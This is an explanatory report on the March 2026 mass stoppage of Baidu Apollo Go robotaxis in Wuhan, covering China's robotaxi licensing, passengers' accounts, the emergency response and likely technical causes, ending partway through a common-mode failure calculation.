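# The Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi outage in Wuhan and China's 2026 freeze on new robotaxi licences

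## How robotaxi services work and how China licenses them

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. The passenger books it through a phone app and only has to give a destination. Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi service. It has run more cars in Wuhan, a city of some 14 million people on the Yangtze, than anywhere else. About 100 of them stopped on Wuhan's roads on the evening of 31 March 2026, and in April China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. Understanding these events requires knowing which parts of the driving happen inside the car, which depend on a data link, and how a Chinese robotaxi company gets permission to carry passengers.

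### Levels of automation

Engineers grade driving automation by how much the human still has to do. China's grades come from a national standard, GB/T 40429-2021. Shanghai's draft rules for automated vehicles, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, use these grades, with Level 2 as combined driver assistance, Level 3 as conditional automation and Level 4 as high automation.

A Level 2 car can steer, brake and keep its lane on a motorway, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that together do all the driving, takes over within set conditions. The human may look away but must take the wheel back on request. At Level 4, the human no longer has to do so. Under Xiamen's draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), a highly automated car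 may still issue a takeover request in some settings, but the people inside may ignore it. The driver's seat can be empty because the system has to get the car to a safe state by itself.

A Level 4 system can drive itself only under certain operating conditions, which vary from system to system. The Xiamen draft lists the usual categories: road layout and surface, traffic infrastructure, temporary road changes, other road users, the natural environment, and network communication and digital map support. If the designers included a network connection in the operating conditions, a car that loses its connection is immediately outside them, even if its sensors and brakes work perfectly.

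### Inside the car and over the network

A robotaxi uses cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and an on-board computer to drive from moment to moment. At city speed it covers more than ten metres a second, so its braking should not depend on a distant server. The tests in the Shanghai draft give a fair idea of what the on-board system must handle. They require the car to respond to traffic lights, lane markings, pedestrians who cross, vehicles that cut in, and objects that its sensors can detect but not identify.

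A dispatch server matches the car with a passenger and sends it the destination over the mobile network, which also carries map updates. Under the Xiamen draft, every car must report its identity, driving mode, position and motion at least once a second. Hangzhou (杭州市) requires operators to run a remote platform with live communication, video and network monitoring, fault warnings, data storage and guidance for the car's decisions. Wuhan has also installed communications units, cameras, radars and road-condition detectors on its roads to prepare for automated cars, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网).

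When the software cannot resolve a situation, a person may be able to help. In remote assistance, somebody in an operations centre advises or authorises the car over a data link, for instance by approving a path around a broken-down lorry, while the automated driving system keeps steering and braking. In remote control, the person drives the car from a console. The Shanghai draft requires both functions in any Level 4 car without a safety operator (an employee aboard who can take over in an emergency). It also requires the company to maintain a backup control link.

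The fullest account of the remote safety operator's job is in the notes to a draft standard from a research academy under the transport ministry, 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025). An Apollo Go company and a unit of Wuhan's transport bureau helped draft the standard. Operators take an alcohol test before the shift, then check the console, the network and the state of the car. On duty they watch the car and its surroundings. If something goes wrong, they report it and, depending on its severity, take over the car, pull it to the roadside or work with staff on the ground.

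The transport ministry's December 2023 guidance, which the academy quotes, limits each remote operator to three cars. Shanghai's draft starts at one car per operator and lets a company apply to raise the limit to three. These ratios make sense if cars get into difficulty one at a time. They also depend on a working connection, since a network fault that strands a car can also cut off its remote operator.

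### Stopping safely

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The driving that brings it there is the minimal risk manoeuvre, which Chinese rules call the minimal risk strategy. For example, the car may signal, change lanes and park on the hard shoulder. In many designs, braking to a halt in its own lane and switching on its hazard lights also counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

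To pull over, a robotaxi needs working sensors, a few more seconds of driving and a place to stop. Stopping in its lane takes little more than brakes, so the car can still do it after worse faults, but on an urban expressway this leaves passengers in a stationary car with fast traffic coming up behind them. After the outage, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said that affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside and not stop in active lanes (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

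The Shanghai draft partly requires this. A Level 4 car must switch to minimal risk mode at once when its system fails or it leaves its operating conditions, and it must be able to change lanes in that mode. This rules out designs that can only stop where they are, but it does not forbid every in-lane stop. If a driverless car then cannot move, the company has two hours from the fault to send somebody to the scene, which is a long time for a car to be stuck on an elevated road.

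### The permit ladder

Robotaxi companies in China move through stages of approval rather than obtaining a single licence. In 2021, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport issued trial rules that set the framework for the lower stages. Shenzhen's draft rules, 深圳市交通运输局's *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, cite the 2021 rules as their basis, as do Xiamen's. Each city writes its own detailed version, so thresholds and stage names vary.

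A company first tests its automated driving on public roads that the city has designated, with trained staff aboard but no passengers. Xiamen's draft requires at least 200 kilometres of reliability driving on a closed site before road testing begins.

In the demonstration application stage, a car may carry people or goods on a trial basis. Xiamen requires the car to have first driven 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in automated mode on the roads in question, with no traffic offences and no at-fault accidents. Under Shanghai's draft, passengers at this stage are volunteers who must understand the risks and sign an agreement.

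Demonstration operation is the stage at which a test fleet may carry passengers as a service. In Xiamen, cars at this stage still run on temporary plates and may use only roads where they have completed demonstration application.

Commercial operation, the top stage, requires a car with a different legal status. Under Shanghai's draft, the vehicle must be in MIIT's catalogue of approved road vehicles or hold an equivalent approval, and must have its own registration and plates from the police. The company also needs the road transport licences that match its service. Nanjing (南京市) divides the upper stages differently and has a "commercial pilot" in which companies may already charge for rides, so a paid robotaxi trip in China does not prove that the service has reached commercial operation.

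Companies take years to move through the licensing stages. China Daily's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) dates Shanghai's first road-test plates, for a 5.6-kilometre stretch, to March 2018 and its first demonstration application licences to 2019. Taxis began demonstration operation in 2023. Companies then had to go back a stage to remove the person from the car, and four of them received licences for driverless demonstration application in July 2024. Eight companies got demonstration operating permits in July 2025. The timeline describes these permits as the city's first, which is hard to reconcile with the demonstration operation that began in 2023 unless the description covers only driverless cars.

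### Who grants what

Cities grant most of the licences. In Shanghai, the economy and informatization commission leads a working group with the transport commission and the police. Xiamen involves the same three branches of government, and Shenzhen adds its development and reform commission. In Shanghai, the company applies, experts review the application, and the working group confirms the company's own declaration that its operation is safe. The company then takes that confirmation to the traffic police to apply for temporary plates. For demonstration operation, the transport commission issues a further notice, and transport officials certify the vehicles for passenger service. Adding cars or changing roads requires a new filing.

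Xiamen's joint group may also end an operation it thinks carries a major safety risk, in which case the company must return its plates. Shanghai's draft requires a company to stop the activity concerned and report within 24 hours after an incident that injures someone, sets off an airbag or has a "social impact", a category broad enough to include a traffic jam in which nobody is hurt.

National ministries set the framework for city rules. Xiamen's draft gives way to later national or provincial policy wherever the two conflict, and such clauses help explain how a decision in Beijing can hold up permits in many places at once. MIIT also decides which vehicle models may enter its catalogue. In November 2023, MIIT and the ministries responsible for public security, housing and transport opened a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 models. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) describe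 the steps in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*. A carmaker and an operator apply together, with the consent of the city government and a recommendation from the provincial industry authority. The four ministries choose the participants. MIIT approves the product after tests, the police register the car, and transport rules govern any paid service.

But that pilot requires a safety operator in the driver's seat, so it was of little use to a company whose business was driverless taxis. The transport ministry's guidance of the following month was hardly less restrictive. It requires a safety operator on board taxis with conditional or high automation, and allows only "fully automated" taxis to rely on remote operators, in designated areas and with the city government's consent. Apollo Go had by then been running driverless cars in Wuhan for more than a year, and Baidu discusses the service under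 the heading of Level 4. In practice, driverless taxis in China developed under city permits, and cities seem either to have read the categories loosely or to have treated demonstration fleets as a separate matter.

### Apollo Go before 31 March 2026

Baidu launched Apollo Go under its Chinese name, Luobo Kuaipao, in August 2021, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu's annual report for 2025, filed two weeks before the outage, gives most of the later dates. Apollo Go began charging fares in Beijing on 25 November 2021 and started paid rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing on 8 August 2022. Since February 2025 it has run without safety operators in every mainland city it serves. The report names eight of these cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

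Wuhan supported robotaxis early. *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (黄, 刘 and 张, 2024), an article in the newspaper *Hubei Daily*, credits the city with China's first policy for fully driverless commercial pilots. Apollo Go's driverless cars operated mainly north of the Yangtze until 27 February 2024, when they first crossed the river. On 19 June 2024, according to Baidu, the driverless service reached "practically the entire Wuhan municipality". The *Hubei Daily* article gives 3,000 square kilometres as the area within reach of all the roads that Wuhan had opened to automated vehicles from any company by the end of 2023. Those roads totalled about 3,379 kilometres in 12 districts. Many accounts, including FintecDaily's, instead give 3,000 square kilometres as Apollo Go's service area.

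Apollo Go's ridership rose steeply. China Daily's *Baidu's robotaxi business a success in Wuhan* reported just over 2 million total orders by January 2023. Baidu (2025) reported 11 million rides by May 2025, and Baidu (2026) reported 20 million by February 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, Apollo Go provided 3.4 million driverless rides, with more than 300,000 in its busiest week. It had provided 1.4 million rides of all kinds in the first quarter. These are the company's own unaudited counts. Its "global footprint" of 26 cities is a looser measure and probably includes places such as St. Gallen in Switzerland, where Apollo Go had only started testing.

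The size of the Wuhan fleet is harder to establish because the published figures count different things. 黄 and colleagues reported nearly 570 automated vehicles in regular service at the end of March 2024, but that total covers the whole city and includes driverless buses. Huanqiu put Apollo Go alone at over 300 cars in 2024. The most reliable count of the Wuhan fleet by itself comes from Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), a Bloomberg story, which reported more than 500 Baidu robotaxis on the city's streets by 1 August 2024 and another 1,000 planned by December. Yicai Global's *Baidu Drops Despite 42% Jump in First-Quarter Profit on AI, Robotaxis* reported over 1,000 driverless vehicles in May 2025, but that figure covers 15 cities worldwide.

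After the outage, The Next Web (2026) reported that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan, while The Edge Singapore (2026) reported "hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities". The second figure covers the whole service and seems out of date compared with Yicai's. The Next Web may have reported the worldwide total as the Wuhan figure. But its figure could also be right, because rides more than doubled during 2025 and Baidu is very unlikely to have managed that without adding cars. If 500 and 1,000 are rough bounds for the Wuhan fleet, the 100 or so cars that stopped on 31 March made up between a tenth and a fifth of it.

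## What happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026

Apollo Go cars began stopping on Wuhan's roads at about 8:45 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March. Around midnight, the police announced that all the passengers were out of the cars and nobody was hurt. Most of the evidence about the hours in between comes from passengers, other drivers and the reporters who spoke to them. The police notice was brief, and Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong as of early September, according to FintecDaily.

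### From the first stops to the police notice

At 8:57 p.m., Wuhan police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* quotes a South China Morning Post report in which the city's transport authority said calls to the traffic police line surged at the same time.

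The first cars had probably stopped at least ten minutes before 8:57. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a woman surnamed Zhou said she boarded at around 8:30 and her car stopped a little over ten minutes later. A man surnamed Lu said at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours. Both times are approximate, but they place the two stops within the same quarter of an hour. Most people would try the company before calling the police, so police reports would lag behind the first stoppages. A search of network or server logs for the stoppage would therefore need to start well before 8:57.

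The cars stopped in widely separated parts of the city. Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, lists the Second Ring Road in Optics Valley, a Second Ring Road ramp in Hankou, the Yuehu Bridge tunnel, the Xiongchu highway and the southern Third Ring Road. Wuhan's ring roads are elevated and have no traffic lights, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Apollo Go had permission to use the city's highways and run trips to the airport, according to WIRED's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways*, so some of its cars were bound to be on fast roads when the fault occurred. Some stopped in fast lanes or in the centre of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, TechNode (2026) reported. In a dashcam recording described by WIRED, a driver passes 16 stationary Apollo Go cars in 90 minutes, several times braking or changing lanes at the last moment to avoid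 one.

Traffic police and transport officials went out to the cars with Apollo Go staff. The police then posted a notice on the social media site Weibo about numerous reports of Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. They gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and said that passengers had got out safely, no one was injured, and the investigation was continuing. WIRED puts the notice at around midnight and Caixin puts it early on Wednesday, 1 April. Accounts that date the outage to April are probably using the date of the notice.

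Baidu made no public statement that night. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Apollo Go had still issued no formal response by 3 April. Its customer service gave conflicting answers. One agent told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and needed a vehicle number to look into a problem. According to Wang, customer service said that operations in Wuhan had resumed. But *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that on 1 April customer service also confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders across the city. The report of a suspension proved correct, and *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes only a partial return by late November.

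### How many cars stopped

The usual figure of about 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer, who said in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that the failure had affected at least 100 Apollo Go vehicles (Reuters, 2026). The Associated Press and Newswav instead attribute "more than 100" to the written police statement, which is probably a mistake. WIRED and Bloomberg, whose story Insurance Journal ran as *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), both cited the statement and wrote that the number of cars was unclear. They would be unlikely to write that if the statement had given a number.

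TechNode's lower figure of "dozens" comes from witnesses and passengers, none of whom could see more than a few roads. The dashcam footage, which shows 16 cars, is also a partial count, as is the figure from another driver, who told WIRED she had seen at least a dozen. These sightings are compatible with a citywide total of 100.

Two other figures are less well supported. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a commentary published in July, a hundred days after the outage, puts the total at about 80 to 100 but gives no source. Kocpc reports that the traffic police raised their figure to about 180 in a follow-up statement. No other account mentions this statement, and the higher number would surely appear in the July commentary if the police had published it.

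It is also unclear which cars count as affected. One passenger's car stopped and restarted four or five times before it parked for good. A tally of cars blocking the road would leave out any that stalled briefly and recovered, as well as those that stopped on quiet streets where nobody called the police. "At least 100" is the best figure available, and the true number may be higher.

### Passengers on the ring roads

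Zhou repeatedly received messages in the car that there was a problem and that she should not open the door. The car then stopped on an elevated road, and she did not dare get out. She tried the emergency contact in the car and customer service in the app, but waited a long time for an answer. The agents promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come an hour and a half later. Traffic police who happened to be passing eventually got her out. She said Apollo Go still charged her the full fare and that customer service did not mention compensation.

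Lu's car stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. He repeatedly rang the number shown on the rear-seat screen, and a video he supplied to City News Service shows the system disconnecting each call. When he got through on the company's ordinary hotline, the agent said a specialist would come. After waiting nearly an hour, he called the police. Traffic officers arrived at around 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver and escorted him off the elevated road, a little over two hours after his car stopped.

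Wang's article for Jiemian News describes a passenger named Lu Guanggu, whose car also stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. His journey took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes or so. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He said the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Apollo Go later offered him a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers, which he thought too little for the lost time and distress.

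The two Lus may be the same man. City News Service's Lu called the SOS system useless and credited the police with his rescue, while Lu Guanggu said the system eventually responded. Both statements could describe the same evening if the button failed for most of it and then worked. If Lu Guanggu's car could pull off the carriageway after an SOS call, no mechanical fault was keeping it in a live lane.

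Other accounts of long waits may also overlap. 凤凰网科技 describes a passenger who sounds very much like Lu. The system repeatedly cut off this passenger's SOS calls, and reaching the hotline took more than 20 attempts. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes a post on the social media app RedNote by someone who spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among lorries. This passenger first called customer service at 9 p.m. Every agent they later reached claimed to have dispatched a specialist, and the order was cancelled some time after 10:30. These five detailed accounts of long waits on elevated roads could come from as few as two people. They show how bad the evening could get, but not how many of the 100 or so cars had passengers in the same position, or how many were empty.

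### Passengers on ordinary streets

FintecDaily reprints an account from Red Star News, a Chinese outlet, of one passenger who got away quickly. The car was a little jerky as it set off but followed the right route, then stopped after turning a corner. The screen displayed a driving system fault, a request to stay inside with the seatbelt fastened, and a notice that staff would arrive within five minutes.

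When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button on the car's ceiling. An agent answered after ten or so seconds, asked about the trip, blamed a network fault and said staff were on their way. The agent offered a refund and said the passenger could get out in the meantime. The door button worked normally, and the passenger walked away.

A college student surnamed He was delayed for much longer. She told WIRED that she was travelling with two friends when their car started to malfunction, stopping four or five times before it finally parked in front of an intersection in eastern Wuhan. Her photograph of the screen shows the same instructions as in the Red Star account, including the promise of staff "in five minutes".

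She took about 30 minutes to reach a customer service agent by phone. The agents kept saying they would report the problem to their superiors, but could not explain the cause or say how long the wait would be. After another hour, the three friends opened the unlocked doors and went home by themselves. The road was not busy, so staying in the car for about 90 minutes had not made them any safer.

Another passenger wrote on RedNote that she had tried every way the app offered to call for help. The phone line would not connect, and the SOS button displayed a message that it was unavailable. Her video shows the button failing. Traffic had stopped completely behind her car, and she forced the door open to get out.

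Zhou, He and the Red Star passenger all describe cars that had trouble before they finally stopped. One displayed warnings, one stopped and restarted several times, and one moved jerkily from the start. These are only three cars, and a passenger's sense of a jerky start is weak evidence. But the failure seems to have developed over several minutes in at least part of the fleet, and any explanation of the outage has to account for that.

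The SOS button connected within seconds for one passenger, cut out for another and was unavailable to a third. This looks more like an overloaded or intermittent service than a complete failure. EVmagz reported that Apollo Go agents blamed "network abnormalities" when local media asked, but the passengers' experiences alone don't show whether a data link was failing or the call centre had too few people.

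### Collisions and the injury record

In photographs, videos and posts on Chinese social media, WIRED found evidence of at least three collisions with stopped robotaxis. In one post, a man wrote that he was driving at more than 40 miles an hour on a highway when the car in front swerved around a stationary Apollo Go car. He could not react in time and hit the robotaxi. His photographs show a tow truck taking away his orange SUV with the front right wing torn off.

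This kind of crash is hard even for an attentive driver to avoid. At 40 miles an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 27 metres before braking, and can't see the robotaxi's hazard lights while the vehicle in front blocks the view.

A woman in Wuhan confirmed to WIRED that she had driven past the scene of a second collision, where a white minivan had run into the back of a parked robotaxi. The rear of the Baidu car was badly damaged, but the two people standing next to the vehicles looked unhurt. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) also mentions at least three accidents, but it only repeats WIRED's number. Wang refers to videos of rear-end collisions and 数智研究社 refers to several such crashes, but neither gives enough detail to show whether they are the same ones.

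The police notice reported no injuries, and press accounts of it mention no collisions. This does not contradict the reports of collisions, since a crash can damage a car without hurting anyone in it. However, the police issued the notice about three hours after the first calls, when someone with a minor injury might not yet have seen a doctor, and its reassurance seems to have been mainly about the robotaxi passengers. FintecDaily repeated the police finding in September without correction. The most reasonable reading is that there were at least three collisions with property damage and no known injuries. It is unknown whether any of the struck robotaxis had people inside.

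### Staying in the car or getting out

In most cases the car doors worked, although headlines often described passengers as "trapped", which suggests locked doors. The traffic officer in The Paper's video said that the doors could be opened but that some passengers hesitated because of heavy traffic, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. The Red Star passenger, He and Lu Guanggu all said the same of their own cars.

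Two accounts, however, suggest that some doors did not open normally. The RedNote user forced her door, and *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) claims that some people could not open theirs. The article is a second-hand account on Oddity Central, a site devoted to curiosities, and carries little weight. The RedNote post is first-hand and harder to dismiss. Either a stiff latch or an unresponsive exit button would fit her description. A few doors quite possibly failed, but locked doors do not explain why people sat in stationary cars for two hours.

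Traffic explains why passengers stayed in their cars. The Associated Press reported that people on a ring road were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane, with vehicles passing on both sides. Gizmodo points out that Wuhan's ring roads are mostly elevated and offer no escape route on foot. A passenger who got out of Lu's car would have had to cross at least one lane of fast lorries in the dark to reach the edge of a viaduct.

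Staying in the car was also dangerous, as the collisions show, but the passenger was protected by a seatbelt, the car's metal body and its flashing hazard lights. For a short wait on a busy elevated road, staying inside was almost certainly the better choice, and Gizmodo considered the warning not to open the door a pretty good one. The risk grows with time, however, because any approaching driver might hit the car, and a great many pass in 90 minutes. In an ordinary breakdown the driver can also put out a warning triangle, but a robotaxi passenger has no duty to do so and probably doesn't know whether the car carries one.

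Apollo Go's on-screen advice made sense only if its staff arrived within five minutes. The same text appeared in He's car at a quiet intersection, where getting out at once would have been safe. The message apparently did not depend on where the car had stopped or how long help would take, though two cars are too few to be sure. The agent who spoke to the Red Star passenger gave better advice, letting the person leave after a short conversation. Most passengers needed similar advice about their own stretch of road, and they could get it only by reaching a person.

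### How well the emergency response worked

Customer service failed first, with waits for an agent ranging from ten-odd seconds to half an hour, and some people never got through on the SOS line. Overload is the most likely reason, at least for the hotline. About 100 cars stopped within a short time, and their passengers tried the SOS button, the app and the phone in turn, so one stopped car could generate dozens of calls. The transport ministry's limit of three cars per remote operator would require at least 34 operators for 100 cars. Apollo Go has not disclosed how many operators were on shift that evening, or whether the people answering the phones could see or move the cars.

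The agents who did answer promised specialists who did not come, and those who spoke to He could only escalate her problem. They also treated passengers differently. One heard about a refund during the call, while Zhou paid in full for a ride that ended on a viaduct.

The shortage of field staff did more harm, because a person on the spot could have moved a car or walked a passenger to safety. Apollo Go's promise of five minutes suggests that the service was designed for single breakdowns. If, for illustration, the company had 20 crews in the city and each needed half an hour per car, including the drive, they would need two and a half hours to deal with 100 cars, and longer once the stopped cars had jammed the roads. Passengers described waits roughly as long as such a queue would produce. A better-run hotline would have made the waits less frightening but not much shorter.

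Traffic police got Zhou and Lu out. The officers had no control over the cars, and they reached Lu with an Apollo Go driver, who was presumably there to move the vehicle by hand. Zhou's rescue was partly luck, since the officers were passing and had not come in answer to her calls. No published account says whether Apollo Go gave the police a list of where its occupied cars had stopped. The company should have known at least their last reported positions, and with such a list officers could have gone first to the cars in fast lanes.

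Everybody was out by about midnight, a respectable result for the police given that a hundred cars were spread over a large city. But the official account somewhat overstates how many passengers were helped. Cheng reported, citing the authorities, that all passengers were "safely assisted out of the vehicles", but He and her friends left without any help, and so did the passenger who forced her door.

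Shanghai's draft rules, which do not apply in Wuhan, set a two-hour limit for reaching a stranded car. Lu's wait exceeded that limit by minutes. Zhou had waited an hour and a half without seeing anyone from Apollo Go, and He's group gave up after about as long.

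## Why about 100 cars stopped at once

The police notice attributed the stoppage to a system failure, which could mean a lost data link, a crashed server, a bad software update or a fault on board the cars. More specific explanations are inferences, though some are good ones.

### What Baidu and Wuhan have disclosed

On 2 April, an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities had begun looking for the root cause and would publish their conclusions in an official notice, according to FintecDaily. They do not seem to have published one. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, a Bloomberg story from late July, reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily reported that Baidu had not described its fixes by early September either. A 27 November report by 虎嗅网 on Baidu's third-quarter results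 and the state of the Wuhan service also gave no cause.

The regulators may know more than they have published. They finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June and then let some cities issue permits again. Baidu probably gave them at least a partial explanation before that.

Press accounts have become more definite without any new evidence. In July, 数智研究社 stated as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered the minimal risk strategy and stopped them where they were. By August, 凤凰网科技 was calling the event a cloud system fault. Neither gives a source. The July account looks like a combination of two guesses from the first days after the outage, one by Zhu Xichan of Tongji University and one by an unnamed industry insider. It may well be right, but it shouldn't count as confirmation of either guess.

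Passengers described cars stopping all over the city within a short time, some after several minutes of trouble. A good explanation has to fit these descriptions and show why all the reports came from Wuhan, although Apollo Go had launched in about 20 Chinese cities.

### A lost link to the cloud

Wang reported that Zhu thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. In a typical design, the car and the server exchange short messages every second or so. If several in a row are missed, the on-board software treats the link as lost and starts a timer. If the link is still down when the timer runs out, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cars all over a city could then stop within minutes of each other.

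This explanation fits the events of that evening well. An unstable link would explain why the car stopped and restarted four or five times before it parked for good. It would also explain why Lu Guanggu's car could pull off the carriageway once the SOS system responded, since a person may then have been able to reach the car and authorise it to move.

Robotaxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost contact with the company's servers in San Francisco at least four times in the spring and summer of 2022, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June alone. These outages left cars unable to move for long periods. The industry therefore knew about this kind of failure almost four years before the Wuhan outage.

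A general mobile network failure is unlikely, because passengers in the stopped cars could still call the police and post videos. If the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, the fault was probably in something only the cars used, such as a gateway between the mobile network and the servers, or the digital certificates the cars use to log in. The cars' mobile carrier could also have failed while passengers' phones used another, but the cars stopped so far apart that the fault would have had to affect much of that carrier's local network.

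If the cars stopped because they lost their link to the server, their logs should show the server's messages ending first and each car stopping after about the same delay. The gateway's records should also show the same cars disconnecting from about 8:45 p.m.

### A failure of the cloud platform

The servers may have failed while the cars' link to them still worked. Tech Brew notes that robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance for a whole fleet on shared cloud systems, so one serious fault can disable many cars. If the servers stop responding, a car can't distinguish this from a lost link. The servers might also keep responding but fail to send something the car needs, such as a new route or an approval. In the worst case, they might send the cars a mistaken command to stop.

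The best evidence for a platform failure is that other services also had trouble. Lu Guanggu's app still showed his trip as active long after the car had stopped, and one passenger's SOS button displayed a message that it was unavailable. Overload could explain the button, but it less easily explains the wrong trip status. That error would be expected if the servers had stopped receiving or processing reports from the cars.

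In *When AI Gets the Power to Gridlock a City*, the software engineer Ruohang Feng infers that Apollo Go runs its cars largely from the cloud, whereas Waymo and Tesla handle the core driving on board. Feng argues that faults in individual cars would appear at random times and places, so a mass stoppage suggests that the cars all depend on the same system.

That much is convincing, but it doesn't show that the cloud was driving the cars. A car can do all its own driving and still be programmed to stop when it loses contact. Waymo's cars, which Feng puts in the on-board group, stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 while waiting for remote approvals. Faults in on-board software don't always appear at random, either. If every car runs the same program, an expired certificate or a faulty date calculation can stop them all in the same minute.

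Baidu's server logs would quickly show whether a server failure stopped the cars. Investigators would look for errors or a restart just before the first stops, then check whether the stopped cars depended on the server that failed. They would also have to explain why other cities were unaffected. Wuhan may have had its own servers.

### A faulty update or an on-board self-check

Feng also lists a faulty over-the-air update among the possible causes. This could explain why only some cars stopped, because companies often send new software to part of a fleet first. A bad map file for Wuhan would also explain why the outage affected only one city. Software that has trouble processing bad data might well produce warnings and a jerky ride before it fails.

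The timing makes new driving software a less likely cause, since a company would not normally install it at 8:45 p.m. on a working day with passengers aboard. But a company can send map data and settings to moving cars. If a corrupted map stopped the cars, it is harder to explain how an SOS call could have freed one, unless an operator bypassed the map or restored the old one. Comparing the software and map versions on the cars would help test whether an update was the cause. If the stopped cars shared a version that the others lacked, and recovered when engineers restored the old one, that would come close to proving it.

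FintecDaily reports that the unnamed industry insider told The Paper the cars had probably met an unexpected situation that set off a safety self-check. The best evidence for this is the fault message on the screen and the repeated warnings that the passenger Zhou received before her car stopped. But this mostly explains how an individual car came to stop. An unexpected situation on one street would stop one car, so something must have triggered the same check in about 100 cars across the city. The trigger could be a lost link, a bad update, or a failure of another shared service, such as the corrections that make satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. Fault codes stored in the cars would show which check failed first and whether the link was still working then.

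On the public evidence, the trouble most likely began in Baidu's servers or in the connection to them, and an on-board routine then stopped the cars. The passengers' accounts do not show whether the servers or the connection failed. An update is still a serious possibility, partly because engineers also update servers, and a bad server update would look exactly like a platform failure from inside the car. A fault that began in the cars seems the least likely, but the screen message is a reason not to dismiss it.

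### Why the rest of the fleet may have kept going

If Apollo Go had between 500 and 1,000 cars in Wuhan, most of them were not in the police count. Tech Brew supports the higher figure, as does a summary attached to Caixin's article. The summary dates that figure to late 2024, but Baidu had planned to add 1,000 cars by then, so the summary may have mistaken the target for an actual count.

Many of the missing cars may have had no passenger. FintecDaily puts the peak workload in Wuhan at 20 rides per car per day. If each ride took 20 minutes, a car would carry passengers for 400 minutes, or 28% of the day, and a fleet of 500 would have about 140 occupied cars on average. The ride count and ride length are probably both too high, though evenings are busier than the average hour. A fault that stopped every occupied car in a fleet of 500 could therefore have produced a count not far from 100,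 while the other cars sat unnoticed at charging stations and kerbs. For a fleet of 1,000, the same calculation gives 280 cars, which is much harder to reconcile with the police officer's figure, even though the officer said "at least".

The fault may also have affected only part of the fleet. Baidu might divide its cars among several servers or mobile carriers, or run different software on older and newer models, so a fault in one server, carrier or software version would stop only the cars that used it. A failure confined to one district is less plausible because the stops were so widely spread.

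Another possibility is that the servers were failing on and off. If so, cars on a simple stretch of road might have kept driving through a failure, while cars that needed a new route or an approval at that moment got stuck.

Baidu could test all of these explanations by listing every Apollo Go car in Wuhan at 8:45 p.m. with its server, mobile carrier, software version and task, and marking the ones that stopped. Anything the stopped cars shared and the others lacked would be the best clue to the cause.

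### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables many machines at once because they all depend on the same thing. Human taxi drivers mostly have separate problems, but robotaxis from one company share programs, maps and servers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how unlikely it is that 100 cars would fail independently in the same hour. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars on the road around the clock, and each fails on average once per 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the company should expect 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 failures an hour, or one every two hours. Five or more failures would occur in the same hour about once in eight months, and ten or more about once in 700,000 years. The probability of 100 in a given hour is below one in 10^180.

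Now suppose that 1% of each car's failure rate comes from a cause that the whole fleet shares. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause then occurs at a rate of 0.01 × 1/1,000 per hour, or once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and stops all 500 cars at once.

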